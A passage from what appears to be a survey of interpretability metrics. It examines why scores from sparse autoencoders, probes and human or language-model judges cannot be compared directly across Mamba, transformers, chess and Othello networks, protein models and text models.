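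Scoring the features of both models would mean comparing mostly similar objects, whereas scoring their neurons would mean comparing unrelated ones. The match between features may overstate the similarity, though, because the best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, and Heap and colleagues found such features even in random networks.

Features are a safe unit for comparing models only if the dictionaries are comparable. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and one of 32,768 for a smaller Pythia model. They measured the overlap of two features as the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. For 99.98% of the Mamba features, the best overlap with a Pythia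 feature exceeded 0.35, which they describe as strong alignment. But they chose this threshold after seeing that the values ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. Even at the highest overlap, 0.41, both features are active on only 41% of the tokens where either is.

One of the few poorly matched Mamba features responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text. Its closest partner in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated things. But the Mamba dictionary was less than half as wide as Pythia's, which left less room for separate features. They acknowledge this confound but argue, on the thin evidence of one pair of features, that the pattern is too specific to come from width alone.

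Dictionary width can affect circuit sizes too. Suppose two models handle opening brackets in the same way, but one model's SAE has a single feature for all brackets and the other's has separate features for round, square and curly ones. Over a varied set of prompts, the circuit contains one feature in the first model and three in the second, but on any single prompt it contains one in both. Dividing by dictionary width doesn't correct for this. With dictionaries of 12,288 and 32,768 features, the second model's circuit would look 2.7 times smaller on a single prompt, even though the mechanism is the same.

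Sparsity has a similar effect. If one model's SAE activates about 20 features per token and another's activates about 100, an analyst will probably find more features contributing to the second model's output, even if both models do the same computation. Matching the number of active features isn't enough either, because that many features may reconstruct one model's activations well and the other's badly.

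### Transformer tools on other models

A tool developed for transformers may put other architectures at a disadvantage. *Not All Attention Is Equal* rates 21 attention methods and alternatives for interpretability on a ten-point scale, and gives grouped-query attention a 6, the same as ordinary attention. One person assigned all the scores, and the survey states that they mainly reflect which tools and theories exist for each architecture. A low score can therefore mean few people have tried to interpret the design.

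*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested several transformer interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that keep a running state. Most of the tools worked. In a comparison between a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer.

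Another of these tools, the logit lens, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see which token the model would predict at that point. In early layers, its predictions were much worse for Mamba than for RWKV, because this Mamba model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write predictions out. The lens therefore recovers the current token from those layers instead of a guess at the next one. A score based on the accuracy of these predictions would rate Mamba's early layers as unreadable, even though the lens output is legible. Transformers can share the matrix in the same way, so this difference does not come from replacing attention.

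Circuit searches can also be adapted to other architectures. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso applied two automatic methods, including ACDC, to Mamba and obtained sparse circuits for IOI, but they had to choose new places to intervene because Mamba has no attention heads. Arora and colleagues' results show that this choice matters, since interventions between layers missed the steps inside them. An analyst who used only those interventions would have recorded a different mechanism for Mamba, although part of the apparent difference came from the tool's limited resolution.

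### Metrics built into a model

Some metrics only apply to one kind of model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by the company Guide Labs in August 2026, uses four metrics that rely on a component called the concept module. Just before the output, this module splits the model's internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k comes from about 33,000 concepts with human-written or machine-written labels, u comes from three times as many concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. If W_y is the list of weights that turns h into the logit of token y, the concept contribution is

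(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

Steerling-8B, the largest model in the study, scored 0.876 on this metric. The other metrics measure whether the module recognises the right concepts in a text, whether k and u carry separate information, and whether each labelled concept promotes suitable words.

The concept contribution counts u in full, so a model could score 1 even if unlabelled concepts determined every word of its output. A model designed without ε always scores 1. An ordinary language model has neither k nor u, so its score is undefined, or 0 if one counts its whole state as ε. Neither result indicates how hard the model is to understand.

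These metrics improve with compute, and the comparison is fair in that the models share a module design and a list of concepts. But the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% with a 10-million-parameter backbone to about 4% in Steerling-8B, so the models differ in more than scale. The researchers believe the fixed list of concepts worsened the smallest models' text predictions. It may also have worsened their interpretability scores, in which case part of the improvement comes from the module becoming a smaller part of the model.

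The metrics also failed to predict how well people could use the concepts. By the end of the main training run, the concept contribution had risen to about 0.85. The researchers then steered the model with its own concepts, and a language model gave the text a combined rating of 1.02 out of 2 for expressing the concept and writing well. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers concluded that the model needed to be trained with steering, and they added this in a later stage of training.

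Unlike the four built-in metrics, this steering test works on models with other architectures. It requires a direction for each concept and a judge of the text. An SAE can supply the directions for an ordinary model, but the model's score would then depend on the quality of the SAE, whereas Steerling's directions are part of the model itself.

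## Can scores for game, protein, vision and language models share one scale?

The metrics in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* need a concept module, so they can't rank models that lack one. Differences between scores from different fields are harder to notice, because many of the scores are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how well features match human concepts. The best features for one chess model scored 0.48 on the positions of pieces, and features of a large protein model matched 48.9% of a list of biological concepts. These similar scores don't show that the two models are about equally easy to interpret, because each field checks features against different correct answers and calculates the score differently. The chess score is an average over 768 questions that a program can answer for any position. The protein score is the share of concepts that passed a threshold,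 and the concepts come from a database with gaps.

### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studied two small transformers with the same architecture. One predicts moves in chess and the other in the board game Othello. Each transformer receives only the list of moves so far, not the board. But the moves determine the board, so a program can work out what is on every square and check whether a feature tracks it.

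The researchers wrote each concept as a function g, which returns 1 if the board has a certain property, such as a knight on f3, and 0 otherwise. Six kinds of piece for each side and 64 squares give 768 of these functions for chess. The first score, coverage, is

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F₁(φ, g),

where the sum runs over all concepts g in the list G. The maximum runs over all features φ and several thresholds for counting a feature as active. F₁ combines precision and recall, as in the tests of vision models against labels. A coverage of 1 would mean that every concept has a feature that is active exactly when the concept is present.

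The second score, board reconstruction, allows several features to represent the same concept. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found features that, when active, correctly indicated a given piece on a given square at least 95% of the time. In another 1,000 games, they placed the piece on that square whenever any of these features was active, then calculated F₁ for the resulting board.

Suppose that a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and that each of four features is active in a different 25 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F₁ is 0.4. Coverage of this concept is therefore also 0.4. The reconstruction is still perfect, because one of the four features is active whenever the knight is on f3.

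The table shows the best scores for pieces or discs on squares. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the correct answers, so its score indicates how much of the board can be read from the activations.

| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
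| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(A breakdown by concept in the same paper gives lower figures for chess, 0.41 and 0.67.) The activations of both networks encode almost the whole board, so the low coverage comes from how the SAE divides up that information.

A score s can be rescaled as (s − b)/(c − b), where the baseline b is the random network's score and the ceiling c is the probe's. Coverage then becomes 0.43 for chess and 0.35 for Othello, which reverses the order of the raw scores. Rescaled reconstruction is still higher for Othello, at 0.96 compared with 0.87 for chess. Which network seems to have the clearer features therefore depends on the choice of score, even with matching architectures and complete answer keys.

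The baseline also varies between concepts in the same game. Karvonen and colleagues tested 14 strategic concepts, and the table shows coverage for four of them.

| Concept | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| The player has a fork | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| The player can give check | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The player has a queen | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.54 for giving check is therefore weaker evidence of learning than a score of 0.38 for forks. Karvonen and colleagues say the random network scores high on some concepts because those concepts correlate with the move number or the notation. For instance, players tend to lose their queens late in the game, so a feature that tracks the move number can score well on whether a player still has a queen.

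Common concepts have a higher baseline even without such a correlation. If a concept is present in a share p of positions, a feature that is always active has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F₁ = 2p / (1 + p).

Always predicting that a property is present gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of positions that have the property. This is 0.52 for p = 0.35, but only 0.02 for p = 0.01. Frequency probably explains the random network's 0.52 for giving check, because a linear probe on that network scored only 0.19. Pieces that haven't moved create a similar problem. In a layer with hardly any information about the board, counting pieces on their starting squares raised the reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52, so these pieces were excluded.

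### Rules for a grandmaster-level network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* starts with features and looks for rules that describe them, whereas researchers measuring coverage start with a concept and look for a matching feature. The paper studies BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The researchers trained sparse replacements for BT4's attention and MLP layers. Each replacement explains more than 60% of the variance in its layer's output, so the features may miss up to 40% of that variance.

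For some features, the researchers looked at the squares where the feature was most active and wrote their hypothesis as a rule that a program can check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
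| The square the network wants to move to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Squares of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| The square the network wants to move from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The researchers give two likely reasons for low recall. The network may have split a concept into narrower ones. If about 60 features each marked some of the squares that pieces move from, each might have a recall of 1.7% even though together they marked every such square. Or the rule may be too broad, because the feature detects something more specific that nobody has identified. Under both explanations, the rule is true of nearly all the squares where the feature is active but doesn't predict where it will be active. On squares that satisfy the rule, a guess that the feature is inactive would be right 98.3% of the time.

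The feature for squares of the king's colour has an F₁ of 0.16, so it would contribute little to a coverage score. It would still qualify for use in board reconstruction, where eligibility depends only on precision.

The whole list has 21 features, out of about 490,000 that the researchers trained for BT4 (16,384 for each attention layer and each MLP layer, across 15 layers). They chose the 21 from among the features they could interpret, and they write that others remain difficult to interpret. An average over the list would describe their selection rather than the network, so it can't be compared with the 0.48 for the smaller chess model.

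The perfect scores for the opponent's knight also mean less than they would in the other chess study. BT4 receives the board position as input, and this feature comes from its first layer, so it mostly repeats the input. The transformer that Karvonen and colleagues studied has to infer the knight's square from the moves. A concept with the same name and the same labels can therefore test different things in two chess networks.

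### Database labels for proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models such as ESM-2 treat amino acids as tokens and learn by predicting hidden ones from the rest of the chain. Interpretability scores for these models usually rely on labels from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark the parts of each protein that have a known function, such as binding zinc. Many labels mark domains, long sections with a characteristic structure or function.

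In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. They compared the features and the model's neurons with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, and counted a match if F₁ exceeded 0.5 both on the proteins used to find the match and on new ones. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 different concepts and the neurons 15. When they shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched any biological concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids.

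Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall so that a domain counts as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. One feature is active at two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. It was never active outside that domain on the test set, but the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's ordinary recall was 0.011 and its F₁ about 0.02. The new definition raises both to 1.

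The change is sensible, since a feature that picks out the same two positions in every such domain is clearly specific to that kind of domain. But the chess studies make no such change. The rule about the king's colour applies to 32 squares on every board, and the feature is active on an average of 2.75 of them. If it were active on two or three of those squares on every board, and the researchers counted a board as found when the feature was active on any of them, its recall would rise from 8.6% to 100% and F₁ from 0.16 to 1.

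The protein definition also makes high recall easy to reach. A feature that is active at a random 1% of positions will hit a domain of 300 amino acids 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Excluding chance matches therefore depends mostly on precision. Precision seems to exclude them here, since the shuffled model had no matches.

Unlike the board in chess, the protein database has gaps. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features Simon and Zou found, and some apparent errors came from missing labels. For example, one feature marks a short pattern called the Nudix box. It was strongly active in one protein without that label, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the same protein. Suppose a feature is active in 100 proteins, of which 50 have the label and another 40 should have it. Its measured precision is 0.5, although its true precision is 0.9.

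### A larger protein model

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) used the same kind of matching to compare two sizes of ESM-2. The larger model has 3 billion parameters and supplies the input to ESMFold, which predicts protein shapes. They trained two types of SAE on each model, a standard TopK design and a Matryoshka design, which arranges features in nested groups from broad to detailed. Each SAE had 20,480 features, with about 100 active per amino acid.

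| | Large model, Matryoshka | Large model, TopK | Small model, Matryoshka | Small model, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts matched, of 476 | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |
| Domains matched, of 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Short motifs matched, of 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The large model's features also had a higher F₁ on more than 400 of the concepts, by an average of 0.25. In vision, by contrast, larger and more accurate models were no easier to interpret on most measures.

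The larger protein model's additional matches may reflect that it has learned more biology, rather than that it is more legible. Most of these matches were domains, which are sections that recur across many proteins. A model with more parameters has more room to store what each domain looks like, and a model can't have a clear feature for a domain it hasn't learned to detect. Parsan and colleagues also found that the large model better predicted which distant parts of a protein touch after folding, a result that doesn't depend on whether its features are readable.

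Linear probes could show whether a low score reflects information the model lacks or information that no single feature captures. Suppose that for one domain, a probe on the small model reaches an F₁ of 0.50 and the best feature 0.45, while a probe on the large model reaches 0.95 and the best feature 0.65. Only the large model's feature passes the threshold of 0.5, but it recovers 68% of the probe's score, while the small model's feature recovers 90%. The large model contains more information about the domain, but a smaller share of it is captured by a single feature. In the chess study, probes recovered nearly the whole board from both networks, so missing information could not explain the low coverage.

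Part of the gap between the model sizes could come from the SAEs, which may have suited the larger model better. The small model's activations have only 320 numbers per amino acid, so 100 active features is hardly a sparse description, while the larger model's activations are much wider. With a different SAE, Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in the same small model, compared with 15% and 20% here. The two studies used different concept lists and proteins, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Parsan and colleagues also note that they compared only two sizes and that SAEs can learn different features from the same data.

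The result is still useful to someone looking for a feature for a known domain, because they will find one more often in the large model. But it doesn't show that the large model's computation as a whole is easier to explain.

### Other answer keys for the same model

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, also studied the small ESM-2 model but compared its features with different reference data. They described the shape of the protein around each amino acid with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and which amino acids are nearby. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active, and counted the feature as annotated if the classifier did significantly better than chance.

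Setlur and colleagues used geometry to annotate between 84% and 94% of features, depending on the layer. Simon and Zou had used Swiss-Prot concepts to label fewer than 20% of features in the same model. Each team trained its own SAEs, but most of the difference probably comes from how they decided whether a feature was annotated. Simon and Zou required an F₁ above 0.5, whereas Setlur and colleagues required statistical significance, which they stress is not the same as predictive strength. A typical feature is active on about 1% of amino acids, so random predictions have an average precision of about 0.01. A classifier that reliably reached an average precision of 0.03 would count as annotating the feature, even though most of its predictions would be wrong.

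The chance level also affects the comparison between geometry and database labels. InterPro labels that apply to whole proteins annotated about 56% of features. For these labels, Setlur and colleagues scored whether the feature was active anywhere in a protein, and random labels already reached an F₁ of about 0.5. Scoring significantly above 0.5 is harder than scoring significantly above 0.01, so the gap between 56% and the 94% for geometry doesn't show how much more geometry explains.

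A geometric key has fewer gaps than a database because a program can calculate it for any protein whose shape is available. But the shapes came from AlphaFold, a neural network, so errors in its predictions would become errors in the key. A biologist also can't read an annotation that is a classifier with 44 inputs as easily as "zinc-binding site", though the classifier can distinguish features that share a database label.

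The share of labelled features reaches 100% if a language model writes the labels. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters, used GPT-5 to describe all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on one layer. The descriptions include 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 binding sites and 2,254 domains. A complete set of descriptions is little evidence of how interpretable the protein model is, because GPT-5 can write a description for any feature, whether or not it is correct.

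Hu and colleagues showed that the features themselves carry biological information. A classifier given only a list of the 64 most active features in each protein assigned 78.9% of enzymes to the correct one of 161 classes, compared with 57.3% for a classifier that used three-letter stretches of the sequence. The feature-based classifier didn't use the features' descriptions, so randomly shuffling the descriptions between features would not change its accuracy.

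Simon and Zou tested descriptions of this kind. Claude described 1,200 features, then used the descriptions and some database information to predict how active each feature would be in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. A feature's score on this test had almost no relation to how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11), so a feature that seems easy to interpret by one measure may seem hard to interpret by the other.

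An SAE can also be trained on the annotations used to score it. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features for known biological concepts and trains a predictor on the annotations to determine when those features should be active. This may well produce more useful features, but it also partly builds in a good match with the annotations. The score is therefore more comparable to a linear probe's than to that of an SAE trained without labels.

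### Features without a name

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features and the answer key has 50 concepts. Each concept matches at least one feature, and 200 features match a concept. The other 800 respond to something real that nobody has named. The score is 100% if we count the concepts that have a matching feature (50 of 50), but 20% if we count the features that have a label (200 of 1,000).

Coverage in chess and concept counts for proteins start from the concepts and use only the best feature for each one, so the 800 nameless features don't affect the result. Automated explanation scores for text start from a sample of features. If the sample includes one of the 800 and the explainer can't describe it, that feature gets a low score and lowers the average. An unfamiliar feature therefore makes a language model look harder to interpret but doesn't change a chess model's score. A concept with no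 feature lowers coverage but has no effect on a test that samples features. Vision researchers have used both approaches. The choice between two images tests a unit whether or not its pattern has a name, while matching with labelled regions can give high scores only for patterns that somebody has labelled.

The way researchers combine scores can also change which model ranks higher. If one model's best features for four concepts have F₁ scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.45, the chess method averages them to get 0.60, while the protein method calculates the share of concepts above 0.5, which is 50%. A second model with scores of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.30 ranks lower by the chess method, with an average of about 0.49, but higher by the protein method, with a share of 75%.

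The table shows how the main answer keys differ.

| Modality | Answer key | Completeness | Score when there is little to find | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Othello, from lists of moves | Board calculated from the moves | Complete for pieces, a short list for strategy | Coverage of 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello, but up to 0.93 for one concept | No feature, or several that each match poorly |
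| Chess, Leela | Rules written for chosen features | 21 features | Depends on how many squares satisfy the rule | A rule that is too coarse or wrong |
| Proteins | Swiss-Prot labels | Many gaps; under 20% of features matched | No biological concept matched in a shuffled model | No feature, no label, or a poor match |
| Images | Labelled regions, or people's choice between two images | Label lists omit many patterns; choices need no list | About 0.5 for choices, somewhat more if people can choose by elimination | With labels, the same as for proteins; with choices, a pattern that people can't recognise |
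| Text | Explanation written by a language model | No list of concepts to complete | 0.5 for balanced detection by guessing, but much higher for some random networks | A poor explanation, a scorer's mistake, or a feature with no short description |

When a score for chess piece positions is low, researchers can rule out a missing label as the cause and can use a probe to rule out that the model doesn't know the positions. For proteins, a low score could have either cause. For text, researchers often have no independent description of what the feature should have represented. Karvonen and colleagues call developing comparable metrics for language "a significant challenge". The same raw score therefore has different possible explanations in each field, and subtracting a baseline doesn't remove this difference.

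### Known rules and unexpected moves

Reading the whole board from a game-playing network's activations doesn't explain everything the network does. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a finding by Vafa and colleagues about an Othello transformer trained on championship games. The transformer can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and researchers can read the board from its activations. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. It had probably memorised common sequences, which a test of board reconstruction wouldn't reveal.

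Cao and colleagues therefore looked for the rules instead of the board, in a transformer trained on random legal games. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves. The researchers also built a label-free detector based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Its AUROC was about 0.68, or about 0.75 with the best of eight SAE designs (chance is 0.50). The network itself gave illegal moves a probability of at most about 7%, so it followed the rules much more reliably than this detector recognised violations.

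A chess feature can match its description perfectly and still have an effect that nobody could predict from that description and the rules of chess. In one position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, White can give checkmate in one move, but BT4 gives that move a probability of only 28.8%. The researchers ablated an "own pawn" feature on just the square g2, and the probability rose to 90.6%. The feature detects the player's own pawns with 100% precision and recall, and the pawn on g2 plays no part in the checkmate. The researchers traced the effect to defensive features that made the network overrate the need to protect its pieces.

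Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more general case in another Leela network. Jenner and colleagues had shown in 2024 that this network looks ahead by representing future moves and using them to choose the next one. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to see which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at the middle layers, but its final choice was different. Using strict criteria, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

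One explanation would be that looking ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated three of the earlier tests:

- They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's next move but one would land was unusually important.
- They ablated single attention links that carry information from that square back to the square of the first move, and the winning move became less likely.
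- They trained a probe to read the later move from the activations, and it succeeded.

The results resembled those for solved puzzles, although the first two effects were somewhat smaller. So the network had looked ahead, but something later overrode the result. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play over attack. Steering the network against this preference led it to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

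Preferring safe moves presumably helps in most positions, since sacrifices usually lose. But it makes the network harder to analyze, because two mechanisms that are each easy to describe can favor different moves. Testing whether features or probes represent the winning line would give similar results for solved and forgotten puzzles, although the network plays the right move only in the solved ones. An analyst who expected the network to play whatever its look-ahead found would be wrong about all 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

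Because each chess puzzle has one clearly best move, the researchers could tell that a middle layer was right and the output wrong. Language tasks often have no agreed solution, so researchers could miss a case where a language model's middle layers contained a better answer than the one it wrote. A chess network can therefore look harder to explain than a language model because its failures are easier to detect.

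## How does the evaluator's own knowledge change the score?

An evaluator needs to know which move wins to notice that a chess network has abandoned it. A weak player without the solution would see a sensible quiet move and nothing that needed explaining. Every score depends in this way on what the evaluator, whether a person or a language model, already knew.

### Subject, tools and model

The most obvious kind of prior knowledge is knowledge of the subject. An evaluator who lacks it will usually get a lower score, but can also get a higher one. In chess, for example, a beginner might describe a feature for pinned pieces as "a piece under attack". This vague description could pass if the test uses random positions as its inactive examples. To catch the mistake, the test needs positions where a piece is under attack but not pinned, and an evaluator has to know chess to think of adding them.

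Experts tend to look for what they already know. The probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) could find only concepts that people had already named.

Common architectures look easier to interpret because evaluators know them and their tools better. Most analysts learned their methods on transformers, where intervening between layers works well. On Mamba, those interventions missed the steps inside the layers. This bias should shrink as people build tools for newer architectures, even though the models stay the same.

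An evaluator may also know the particular model from earlier papers that mapped it. This usually makes the model look easier to interpret, as when Claude listed the heads of the IOI circuit from memory. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk in their test on Llama-3-8B by choosing a circuit whose description was published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they used.

A published analysis of a circuit can also mislead an evaluator. One circuit in LLaMA-7B completes sentences such as "Box C contains the" after a list of which object is in which box. The original analysis labelled a large group of the circuit's heads as retrieving the answer, but both systems that Haklay and colleagues tested found several heads in the group that didn't consistently do so. An analyst who started from the published label might finish sooner but reach the wrong conclusion.

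An evaluator's knowledge of where a network does something may also be accurate only under the conditions in which they learned it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* studied Maia-3, a chess network that takes a player's rating as an input and imitates play at that level. It measured how much each attention head affected a move, and used this to calculate the average depth of the computation. For knight forks, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 with the weights fixed moved the average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. Someone who had learned where the fork heads are at 700 would tend to look too early in the network at 2500.

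### Three chess players

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* used three raters with very different knowledge of chess. Their Elo ratings were above 2100, 2000 and 1000. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2000 should take over 99% of the points against one rated 1000. The raters scored features of the Leela network BT4 from 1 to 5 on how consistent each feature's activity was and how complex it seemed. The features came from sparse replacements for the network's MLP layers (transcoder features) and attention layers (attention features).

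| | Mean consistency | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The paper gives only these averages, without each player's scores, the number of features they rated or how well they agreed, so the panel provides no evidence about the effect of chess skill. The 4.15 average could come from three scores near 4.15, or from scores of 4.9, 4.8 and 2.75. Even individual scores wouldn't show what caused a difference, because with one person at each level, a low score from the weakest player might only mean that this player was a strict rater.

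A panel of three is more useful for comparing kinds of features, because a strict rater is strict about all of them. If the players count equally, the gap of 2.10 between transcoder features and neurons adds up to 6.3 points across the three. One player can contribute at most 4 points, by giving 5 to one kind and 1 to the other, so at least two players must have found the transcoder features more consistent. The gap of 0.42 between transcoder and attention features adds up to only 1.26 points, which could come from one player. To keep the comparison blind, the players rated attention features without seeing which squares the attention drew on. The researchers expect the full display would have made these features easier to interpret, so its absence may explain some of the gap.

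Even the panel's strongest member was weaker at chess than the network, BT4, which beat this player 5–0 without searching ahead. The researchers show a knight sacrifice that BT4 prefers but such a player might miss. They also suggest that they may have failed to interpret some features because of their own limited ability to understand properties of the whole board.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

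Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that even the best players lack, and then tried to teach them. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through future moves. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play it chose with a worse line it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the activations that separates the two:

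minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves along the chosen line and the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps the direction sparse. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve complex ideas.

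Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- For teachability, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the concept, and checked whether it then chose the full version's move more often in new positions of the same kind. They required a student that initially agreed with the full version on fewer than 20% of moves. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
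- For novelty, they tried to rebuild v from patterns in the network's activations, using AlphaZero's own games in one case and human games in the other. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated another 27.1% of those left.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares games, not what players know, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play.

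Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human study. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
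|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores can only change by whole puzzles, so this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

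It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning the specific concepts. The grandmasters had no control, whereas the student networks were compared with a control trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the lesson may have just primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players at this level already do so.

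One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were missing. The grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, lets Black chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The resulting position differs only in the pawn on h6, which weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster, who called the idea in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural".

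One way to tell whether this concept was hard to interpret or only new is to see how much of the difficulty a lesson removes. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the initial failure came from lack of exposure. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time, so the remaining failures might reflect lasting difficulty or might have been reduced by a longer lesson.

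The answer also depends on what counts as understanding. If it means predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions, the grandmasters partly succeeded, and they didn't have to state the concept to do so. Schut and colleagues found their concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying, and they concede that it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. An evaluator who asked for a written description would therefore probably record a failure, despite the grandmasters' partial success on new positions.

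*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is a broad claim to base on concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. It is also based on four of the best players in the world, and a club player might learn nothing from the same lesson.

### Language models as judges

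Language models write and test most automated explanations, so their knowledge of the subject also affects the scores. On text, their judgements tend to agree with people's. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o and human annotators rate the same 100 features of a language model. GPT-4o and the annotators put nearly the same share of features in each interpretability category, and most of their scores differed by less than 2 points. *SAEBench*, which uses passages of web text, also cites earlier evidence that its kind of judging correlates with human judgement. Neither result shows that a language model used as a judge can interpret protein sequences.

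*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that predicts protein structure and reports that its language-model judge focused largely on which amino acids were present. Suppose one feature is active at every cysteine (an amino acid) and another at every sharp turn in the chain, whatever the amino acid. A judge that reads only the amino acid sequence would rate the first as clear and the second as noise, although a program with access to the protein's shape could easily describe the second.

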